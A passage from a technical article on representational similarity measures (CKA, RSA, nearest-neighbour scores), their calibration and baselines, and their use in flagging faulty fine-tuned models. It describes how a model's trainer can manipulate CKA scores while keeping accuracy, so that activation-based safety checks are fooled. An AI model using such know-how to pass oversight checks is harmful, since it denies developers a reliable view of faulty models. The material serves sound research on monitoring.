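3. Correlate the two lists. The usual choice is Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the distances.

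The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so RSA suits thousands of inputs better than millions.

The choice of distance determines which transformations of the activations RSA ignores. With Euclidean distance, it ignores rotation and uniform scaling. The original method and Wu and Khosla instead use 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors across neurons. That correlation subtracts each vector's average over the neurons, and rotating the representation can change this average and therefore the score.

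RSA and linear CKA look different but share most of their mathematics. As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes, both in essence compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, makes the link exact. If K = XXᵀ, the squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

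Centring the table D makes every row and column average zero. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j, leaving −2 times the centred version of K. Multiplying two tables by the same number doesn't change their cosine similarity, so RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred tables and cosine similarity equals linear CKA exactly.

The usual forms of RSA leave out the centring, which can raise the score. Distances are never negative, so two uncentred distance tables tend to look similar even when the models have nothing in common. Suppose model X puts inputs 1 and 2 at the same point and input 3 elsewhere, while model Y puts all three on a line with input 3 halfway between the others. Linear CKA is 0, but the cosine similarity between the uncentred tables is 1/3. Williams points out that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower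 value. His result doesn't cover Spearman correlation, which is harder to analyse.

These choices change the RSA score even for the four inputs of the square example. Spearman correlation of the distances gives 0.87, and Pearson correlation of the squared distances gives 0.59. Cosine similarity of the squared distances gives 0.91 without centring and 0.78 with centring, which equals the CKA score.

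### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most distances and compares only which inputs lie close together:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in model X, and the vertical bars denote the number of inputs that the two sets share. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) rescale each activation to length 1 and limit extreme values. They then find each input's k nearest neighbours in each model by dot product, count the overlap, divide by k and average over the inputs.

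Changes that leave the sets of neighbours intact don't affect the score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the distances to those neighbours need not agree, and that their order within the set doesn't matter. In the square example with k = 2, each input's neighbours in both models are the two inputs that share its colour or its shape, so the score is 1. With k = 1 the result is arbitrary, because in model X those two neighbours are equally close. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore includes a fixed tie-breaking rule in its definition.

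*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) popularised the neighbour score for comparing large models, adopting it after CKA had shown only a weak trend of agreement between them. The paper argues that CKA takes account of every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not matter. It also derives the neighbour score from CKA by restricting CKA's sum to pairs that are neighbours in both models, counting each such pair as 1, and dividing the total by nk.

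The score depends heavily on k and on the number of inputs, n. It is always 1 when k includes every other input, and unrelated models score about k/n by chance. Koepke and colleagues compared an image model with a language model on images and their captions, using k = 10. The score was 0.135 when they searched for neighbours among 1,024 pairs and 0.008 among 15 million. A larger collection contains closer neighbours, so the same k tests similarity at a finer scale. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same k and similar inputs. An exact search compares every input with every other, and at the largest scale Koepke and colleagues used Faiss, a library built for such searches.

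The neighbour score and RSA use different scales, so a lower neighbour score doesn't show that two models agree less about close inputs than about distant ones. Wu and Khosla's version of RSA allows this comparison by ranking all distances once, then giving nearby pairs more weight in the correlation. On web text, the average score across pairs of language models was about 0.53 over all pairs of inputs, but only about 0.10 when the neighbourhoods contained the nearest 0.5% of inputs. The models agreed on the broad arrangement of texts but much less on which of two similar texts was closer to a third.

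### When a small direction controls the output

In a second example, the inputs are the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two patterns (plain or striped). Both models place inputs at +c or −c along a colour direction. Model X also places them at +1 or −1 according to shape, while model Y does so according to pattern. Over the eight inputs, colour, shape and pattern are uncorrelated, so XᵀX and YᵀY both equal diag(8c², 8), and the only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 8c². Therefore

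CKA = (8c²)² / ((8c²)² + 8²) = c⁴ / (c⁴ + 1)

At c = 1 the score is 0.5, which fits two models that share one of their two directions. At c = 3 the score is 0.99, though the models still share only one direction. If the later layers of model X used only shape and those of model Y used only pattern, the two models would give different answers on half the inputs, but their activations would still have a CKA score near 1.

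The other measures respond differently as the shared direction grows:

| Measure | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Linear prediction (R², either direction) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
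| RSA, Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SVCCA jumps to 1 once the small direction accounts for less than 1% of the variance, because it then drops that direction. RSA with Spearman correlation stops rising once c is above 1, because making colour larger then doesn't change the order of the distances. The neighbour score with k = 1 stays at 0 because each input's nearest neighbour differs from it only in pattern in model X and only in shape in model Y. With k = 3 and c above 1, the neighbours would be the other inputs of the same colour, so the score would be 1. These examples contain no noise. In a real network, noise can also reorder close neighbours, so a low neighbour score has more than one possible cause.

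The same weakness appears in trained networks. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the distance between replicates. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a simple classifier trained on the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes passed its threshold after they had deleted about 85%, and PWCCA after about 55%.

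Removing the largest components of a representation can sharply lower its similarity to the original. *Geometric Stability* (2026) constructed representations with a few large components and many small ones, then removed only the largest. CKA with the original fell from 1 to 0.27, and the Procrustes score fell from 1 to 0.39.

A researcher who suspects a small but important difference can remove the largest shared directions from both models' activations and compute the score again. In the eight-input example, removing colour lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0. In a large model, it is hard to decide how many directions to remove, because the many tiny components may be mostly noise.

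### Matching the measure to the question

Each measure suits a different question about two models:

| Question | Measure | What it ignores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the models contain the same linearly readable information? | Mean canonical correlation | Every invertible linear map | Needs far more inputs than neurons, and counts noise fully |
| Do they contain the same information in their main directions? | SVCCA or PWCCA | SVCCA: rotation and uniform scaling; PWCCA: uniform scaling | Depends on the cutoff or the weights |
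| Does one model contain what the other contains? | Linear prediction, in both directions | Any invertible linear map of the predicting model; rotation and uniform scaling of the other | Needs separate inputs for fitting and scoring |
| Do the two clouds of activations have the same shape? | Procrustes similarity | Rotation and uniform scaling | Large directions count for more |
| Do the models agree on the strongest relations among inputs? | Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | Can miss small directions entirely |
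| Do they put pairs of inputs in the same order of distance? | RSA with Spearman correlation | With Euclidean distance: rotation, uniform scaling and any change that preserves the order | Varies with the choice of distance |
| Does each input keep the same close neighbours? | Mutual nearest-neighbour score | All distances, and the order among the k neighbours | Varies with k and the number of inputs |

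## Deciding whether a score is unusual

A CKA score of 0.6 between two models can be high, ordinary or worryingly low. Two unrelated networks can reach 0.6 if their layers are wide and the inputs few, while two replicates might normally score 0.95. To interpret a score, researchers need baseline scores from models whose relationship is already known, computed with the same measure on the same number of inputs. They can use unrelated models to judge whether two models have anything in common, and harmless replicates to judge whether a model differs more than it should.

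### Why unrelated models score above zero

Gröger and colleagues worked out why CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score. Suppose X has d_X neurons and Y has d_Y, each with variance 1, and no neuron is related to any other. After centring, each entry of XᵀY/(n − 1) is the covariance between one neuron of X and one of Y over n inputs. The true covariance is 0, but a finite sample leaves some noise, and the squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. With d_X × d_Y entries, the expected total is

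E‖XᵀY/(n − 1)‖_F² = d_X d_Y / (n − 1)

CKA divides this by the sizes of the two models' own covariance matrices, which are about √d_X and √d_Y when there are many more inputs than neurons. The chance score is therefore about √(d_X d_Y)/(n − 1), or roughly d/n for two layers of width d compared on n inputs.

When layers are wide, noise also enlarges the denominator, which keeps the score below 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for random data that covers this case. For two layers of equal width d compared on n inputs, it simplifies to d/(d + n + 1).

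The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much lower chance level. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours. If the models are unrelated, each of the k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among the k neighbours in the other, so the average score is k/(n − 1). The width of the layers makes no difference. For random data, the two chance levels compare as follows:

| Inputs | Neurons per layer | CKA | Neighbour score, k = 10 |
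|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level of CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

√(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1), with r = (tr K)² / ‖K‖_F²

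Here K is the centred version of XXᵀ or YYᵀ, and r is the effective number of dimensions, which equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and m if it is spread evenly over m directions. Two layers of 4,096 neurons with only 50 effective dimensions each would have a chance level of 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, rather than 0.80.

Width also inflates the scores of models that do have something in common, so a wider model can look more similar to a reference model just because it is wider. Gröger and colleagues proved that for noisy representations with a shared signal, however weak, CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. If the true CKA is 0.25, a rough calculation gives an expected score of 0.63 with as many neurons as inputs, and 0.92 with eight times as many neurons as inputs.

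### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. This raises the chance level further, because the highest of many scores is usually above the average even when the models are unrelated.

Suppose the chance scores of the layer pairs vary around an average μ with spread σ, and large deviations are at least as rare as in a bell curve. Then the probability that a given pair's score exceeds μ by more than t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). With M pairs, the probability that at least one score does so is at most M exp(−t²/2σ²). This bound falls below 1 only when t exceeds σ√(2 ln M), so we can expect the highest score to exceed μ by an amount on the order of σ√(ln M).

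Two 12-layer models have M = 144 layer pairs, so √(2 ln M) is about 3.2. A 32-layer and an 80-layer model have 2,560 pairs, which raises it to about 4.0. The real increase is usually smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores rise and fall together. But deeper models also tend to be wider, and the two biases then add up. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of simulated models with random numbers, the highest CKA was clearly larger for 128-layer models than for two-layer ones.

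### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly from the activations, with a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score s for the two representations with their rows correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X is paired with a random input in Y, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.
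3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the original, and take the one at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st lowest of 201 scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).
5. Compute the calibrated score, max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0), where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1.

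Shuffling preserves each model's width, dominant directions and arrangement of the inputs, and removes only the correspondence between the two models.

If the observed CKA is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is (0.62 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.24, so the observed CKA is about a quarter of the way from the threshold to perfect similarity. Another pair of models with a raw score of only 0.30 and a threshold of 0.04 would get a calibrated score of 0.27, slightly higher than the first pair's despite the much lower raw score.

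The p-value counts the correctly matched order as one of the possible orders, so it can never be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler formula b/K is a mistake. In their example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, b/K will give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove those false findings. The same would happen in tests of thousands of neurons or features in a language model.

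The procedure also assumes that the rows are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Tokens from the same text violate this assumption because they resemble each other in both models, so the researcher should shuffle whole texts, keeping each text's tokens together.

To calibrate the highest score over many layers, the researcher has to repeat the search in every shuffle:

1. Score every pair of layers and record the highest score.
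2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to all layers of the second model.
3. Score every pair of layers again and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, then compute the threshold, p-value and calibrated score from these maxima as before.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the maximum still grows with the number of layers. The full procedure is fast for most measures, since shuffling only relabels a table of input similarities already in memory. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on a graphics card from 2017.

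### Debiased CKA

For CKA there is also a direct correction. Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ compares an input with itself, so it is positive in every model and raises the score whatever the models represent. Debiased CKA removes these entries. Let K and L be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and define

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + S(K)S(L)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where S is the sum of all entries of a matrix. The last two terms inside the brackets do the centring without reintroducing the bias. Debiased CKA is then H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)).

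*From Plato to Aristotle* shows that under random pairing this score averages exactly 0, with a variance of 2/(n(n − 3)). With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.0014, so even a score of 0.01 is well above chance. Small negative scores are possible and have no special meaning.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much debiasing CKA can matter by comparing layers of image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was substantial, but it was just as high after the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA was about zero in both cases. For brain scans (fMRI), debiased CKA was slightly positive when the scans matched the images and zero after shuffling.

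Debiased CKA can also be too low when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that it can then be arbitrarily small even for perfectly aligned representations. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can usually read every neuron of an artificial network, but it would also affect someone who kept only a random subset of neurons to save memory.

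*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure and the neighbour score as a check, because the neighbour score is noisy on small datasets. This is a sensible default for comparing models of different widths, but a maximum over layers still needs to be calibrated.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Calibration has changed the interpretation of a well-known claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Its main evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of image models.

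Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 language models and 17 image models, which make 204 pairs. They used 1,024 images with captions and took the highest score over all layer pairs for each model pair. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score with k = 10 barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both measures.

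They therefore proposed that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. A version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between close inputs showed no significant similarity for most pairs after calibration. This is a weaker form of the original hypothesis, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on all neighbours.

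Later papers dispute both halves of this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applied the same calibration to the same 204 pairs but added a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The trees' overlap also increased with capability, which suggests that convergence isn't limited to local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that such links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the tree measure largely repeats the neighbour score.

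*From Plato to Aristotle* also found that calibrating the maximum score over layers can remove or reverse a trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. If those dimensions increase quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When the comparison used fixed middle or final layers, the trend kept its direction in all four families tested. The LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes, which have six possible orderings, so its p-value cannot be below 1/6.

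The papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01 across all models, but *From Plato to Aristotle* found changes of 0.06 or less within each family. The papers measured the trend differently, which may explain some of the gap.

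Koepke and colleagues question how local the surviving agreement is. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, a neighbourhood covers about 1% of the collection, which can group animals with animals but is too coarse to pick out one breed of dog. When they used a million inputs and kept k at 10, more capable language models no longer agreed with the image model more than less capable ones did. The trend returned when they set k to 1% of the collection. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer went with higher agreement with the image model.

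The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, which is that image and language models agree on broad categories and that, at least until recently, this agreement increased as language models became more capable. It is still unclear whether the models' overall arrangements of inputs converge.

### Chance is the wrong baseline for an alarm

Two models can be far more similar than chance would predict and still differ in ways that matter. On 15 million image-caption pairs, Koepke and colleagues found a neighbour score of 0.008, about 12,000 times the chance level, yet the models disagreed on more than 99% of neighbours. Pairs of models that both process images, or both process text, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the study's larger collections. Koepke and colleagues therefore compared scores with the agreement between good models of the same kind.

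A test against chance is almost useless for detecting a faulty model. All 204 pairs passed it, although each consisted of an image model and a text model. A fine-tuned model compared with its base model would pass easily, even if fine-tuning had taught it something dangerous. The right baseline is the spread of scores among harmless replicates, because it shows whether the model differs from the reference more than harmless models do.

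Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model 19 times on data known to be harmless, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models have CKA scores between 0.91 and 0.96 with the base model. Another model, fine-tuned in the same way on a similar amount of unchecked data, scores 0.84. This is lower than all 19 replicates, even though the model's calibrated score would be a reassuring 0.82 if the chance threshold were 0.10. The formula for p-values from shuffling, with replicates in place of shuffles, gives p = (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. To reach 0.01, the developer would need 99 replicates.

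An unusual score shows only that the model differs from the replicates, not that it has a fault. It may differ only because the unchecked data covers another subject. The replicates should match the suspect model in everything except the possible fault, including the amount and type of data and the length of training.

The training recipe affects how much replicates differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs reached a CKA within 0.01 of perfect similarity, however much data they had. With a penalty, pairs did so reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. A normal model trained without the penalty would therefore have looked faulty when compared with replicates trained with it.

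One or two replicates are not enough to estimate the spread. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a related experiment whose control was to switch off randomly chosen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In one model, the control gave a result of 36% with the original random seed but averaged 8% over eight other seeds, ranging from under 1% to 28%. In another model, the original seed was typical. The paper recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or unexpected.

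Training many replicates of a large language model from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, but repeating only the fine-tuning costs much less. Researchers already use sets of replicates for smaller models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark, ReSi, that includes tests on such sets.

### How many models a test needs

A researcher who has several models known to be faulty and several known to be harmless can use a permutation test, which shuffles the models' labels, to check whether a score separates the two groups. With three models in each group, there are 20 ways to choose which three to call faulty. Suppose the researcher predicted that faulty models would be less similar to the base model, and the three faulty models do have the three lowest similarity scores. The correct labelling then gives the most extreme of the 20 results, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. A one-sided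 permutation test on six models cannot give a lower p-value, however large the difference between the groups.

In a two-sided test, swapping the two groups gives the same result. With three models in each group, that leaves 10 distinct outcomes and a minimum p-value of 0.1. Phipson and Smyth point out this loss of distinct outcomes for two-sided tests on groups of equal size. Four models in each group allow 70 labellings and a one-sided minimum of 0.014, and five allow 252 labellings and a one-sided minimum of 0.004. With one toxic and one non-toxic model, there are two labellings, so p cannot be below 0.5.

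Adding inputs doesn't help, because it makes each score more precise without adding any models. Counting each pair of models as a separate observation doesn't help either. Six models form 15 pairs, but each model appears in five of them, so one odd model can affect a third of the scores. The shuffle must therefore reassign labels between whole models, not between pairs.

### How often an alarm is right

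If faulty models are rare, even a good test can flag more harmless models than faulty ones. Suppose 1% of models are faulty, and a test flags 90% of faulty models and 5% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty models and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, are faulty.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faulty models. If it lowered the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 60%, there would be 60 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 55% of alarms would be correct. But the developer would miss 40 faulty models instead of 10. Which threshold is better depends on how the effort of investigating a harmless model compares with the harm of releasing a faulty one.

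Low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. If a test detects 90% of faults, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% or lower for at least half of its alarms to be correct. The developer would need at least 109 harmless replicates to get a p-value that low for a single model.

Checking many layers makes false alarms more common. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. To correct for this, the developer can find each replicate's most unusual result across all 20 comparisons, and compare the suspect model's most unusual result with those.

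An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 15% and identifies a model to examine more closely. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to about 77%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Errors in two similarity scores computed from the same activations are unlikely to be independent, so the second test should use different evidence, such as the model's behaviour on inputs chosen to trigger the suspected fault.

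## What activation similarity says about behaviour

An activation similarity score alone does not establish whether a model will behave like a trusted one, even when the score is unusually high or low. It is hard to say how often predictions based on the score are wrong for ordinary trained models, and benchmark results are mixed.

### The same outputs from different activations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses about the simplest network that has internal activations, one with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. The network maps an input x to a hidden activation h = W₁x, and then to an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because the second layer's new weights undo Q.

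Suppose a network has to output the colour and shape of the four inputs in the square example. One solution sets both W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix. Another sets W₁ to diag(3, 1) and W₂ to diag(1/3, 1). The two networks always give the same outputs, but the CKA score between their hidden activations is 0.78. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the outputs but leaves the hidden activations, and therefore every similarity score, unchanged.

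Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that minimise the training error, and sorted them into four types. "Size" here means the squared Frobenius norm.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Do the training data fix the similarities between inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | No |
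| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

For solution types where the data fix the similarities between activations, two networks of the same type can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA and Procrustes ignore. The other two types allow almost any arrangement of activations. In one task, a network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. One general solution had hidden activations that formed the shape of an elephant, and their similarities didn't reflect the hierarchy at all. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations.

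Noise can favour some solutions over others. If random noise with variance σ² affects the inputs, the expected error rises by

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖_F²

The effect of input noise on the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, in which Q cancels out. Requiring robustness to input noise therefore selects least-squares solutions, but their hidden activations can still be almost anything.

Noise in the weights affects each layer separately, so Q no longer cancels. The hidden activations multiply any error in W₂, so that error affects the output more if Q makes the activations large. If Q makes them small, W₂ has to be large to compensate, and it then amplifies errors in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error depends on the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂, and the minimum representation-norm solution minimises this sum. In the colour and shape example, small random errors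 of equal variance in every weight cause about 2.8 times as much output error in the stretched network as in the other one.

Good performance on new data doesn't determine a network's internal representation. Braun and colleagues showed that solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset can still have arbitrary hidden activations. When they moved at random through the possible solutions, RSA scores involving the types whose activations are free to vary fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores for how well one network's activations linearly predict the other's depended more on the types of solution than on whether the functions matched.

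Nonlinear networks can also produce the same behaviour with different activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Adding neurons that have no effect on the next layer also changes the representation, but leaves the output exactly the same. These expanded networks lost accuracy sooner when the researchers added noise to the weights.

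These results describe what is possible rather than what training usually produces. Training from small starting weights, or with a penalty on large weights, tends to favour solutions with small norms, which leave less freedom. This fits the earlier finding that pairs of linear autoencoders reached near-perfect CKA only with such a penalty. Scores are therefore easier to interpret when both models were trained with the same recipe than when one model's training history is unknown.

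### Changing CKA without changing the outputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single input's activation can destroy a CKA score. Take two identical copies of a representation with n inputs, and move one input x further and further away in one copy. The CKA score between the copies approaches

(‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √r / (n − 1)

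where r is the effective number of dimensions. With 10,000 inputs, 50 effective dimensions and an x of typical length, the limit is 0.0007, though 9,999 inputs haven't moved. The moved input comes to account for nearly all the variance, so the altered copy does little more than separate that input from the rest. If the next layer ignores the direction of the move, the network's output doesn't change.

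Davari and colleagues tested a less extreme change on an image classifier, using its last hidden layer and 10,000 images from ten categories. They moved the activations of some images in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between categories. CKA quickly fell to about 0, yet a single linear classifier could still label over 90% of the images correctly in both versions. They had to move the activations much further to get a similar drop when they changed only one image's activations.

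They also trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers, with a second training objective that kept its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the scores between all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered them. They could make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one altered network, training had pushed the activations for part of a single category far in one direction, much as in the theorem, although the objectives did not specify how to change the scores.

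High similarity scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, even though those layers detected very different image patterns.

Most of these changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that they may never arise in many applications. But outliers also occur naturally, such as massive activations in language models. Deliberate changes matter when a model comes from an untrusted source, because whoever controls the training may be able to adjust a CKA score with little loss of accuracy. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe.

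### Simple features take up more of the variance

Even without any manipulation, a network may devote most of its activation variance to one feature and very little to another that matters just as much for its outputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. The networks had to report two features:

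- easy: the value of one input
- hard: whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1

The networks in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) learned to report both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly, even on new data. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and hardly any trace of the hard one.

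Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. The easy feature's share kept growing after the network had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

There are also more ways to compute a hard feature than an easy one. For example, a network can check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by computing "at least one, but not both", or by computing "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate results, and so different activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

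This bias can make RSA scores misleading. In one comparison, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another, networks trained on the same set of hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this also undermines baselines. If replicates represent a hard feature in incompatible ways, their similarity scores will be low even though they all compute it correctly, and a faulty model could then fall within the normal range.

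Fine-tuning comes last in training, so a behaviour it adds may also take up little of the variance in activations, although this extrapolates from small networks. The bias towards features learned earlier also appeared in transformers and image networks, but Lampinen and colleagues found that some combinations of architecture, task and training method could reverse it.

Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. Measures that ignore variance, such as CCA, give noise as much weight as signal, and only two directions in the small network's last hidden layer affect the output. As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues discuss homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a feature at every step, yet no simple method could find that feature in the activations. The technique is too slow for many practical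 uses, so the example mainly shows that computation doesn't require readable activations.

### How well scores track behaviour

To find out how much these problems matter in practice, researchers check scores against models whose differences they already know. Ding and colleagues set up an early test of this kind. They took the best-performing representation in a set as the reference, then measured how far every other one was from it in activations and in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations in about the same order as the accuracy differences do. For BERT models, the rank correlations were:

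| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment, by a classifier trained on the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment, by a classifier trained on the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
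| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the most encouraging for safety. The 100 models in that test performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Scores computed only from activations on ordinary sentences still gave some indication of how the models would behave on the misleading pairs. But when both seeds varied, the scores gave almost no indication of this behaviour.

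Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, language and images. It has six tests:

- Accuracy difference: do lower similarity scores go with larger differences in accuracy?
- Output difference: do they go with larger differences in the probabilities the models assign?
- Random labels: can the measure tell apart models trained with different shares of random labels?
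- Shortcuts: can it tell apart models trained with artificial clues that leak the right label more or less often?
- Augmentation: can it tell apart models trained with different amounts of altered data?
- Layer order: do layers of one model become less similar the further apart they are?

In the random-label, shortcut and augmentation tests, each group contains five models that differ in their random seed. A measure scores 1 if it rates every pair from the same group as more similar than every pair from different groups. Random guessing would score about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five. The other tests use rank correlations, with higher values again better. For BERT models classifying film reviews, the results were:

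| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard | PWCCA | Best of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
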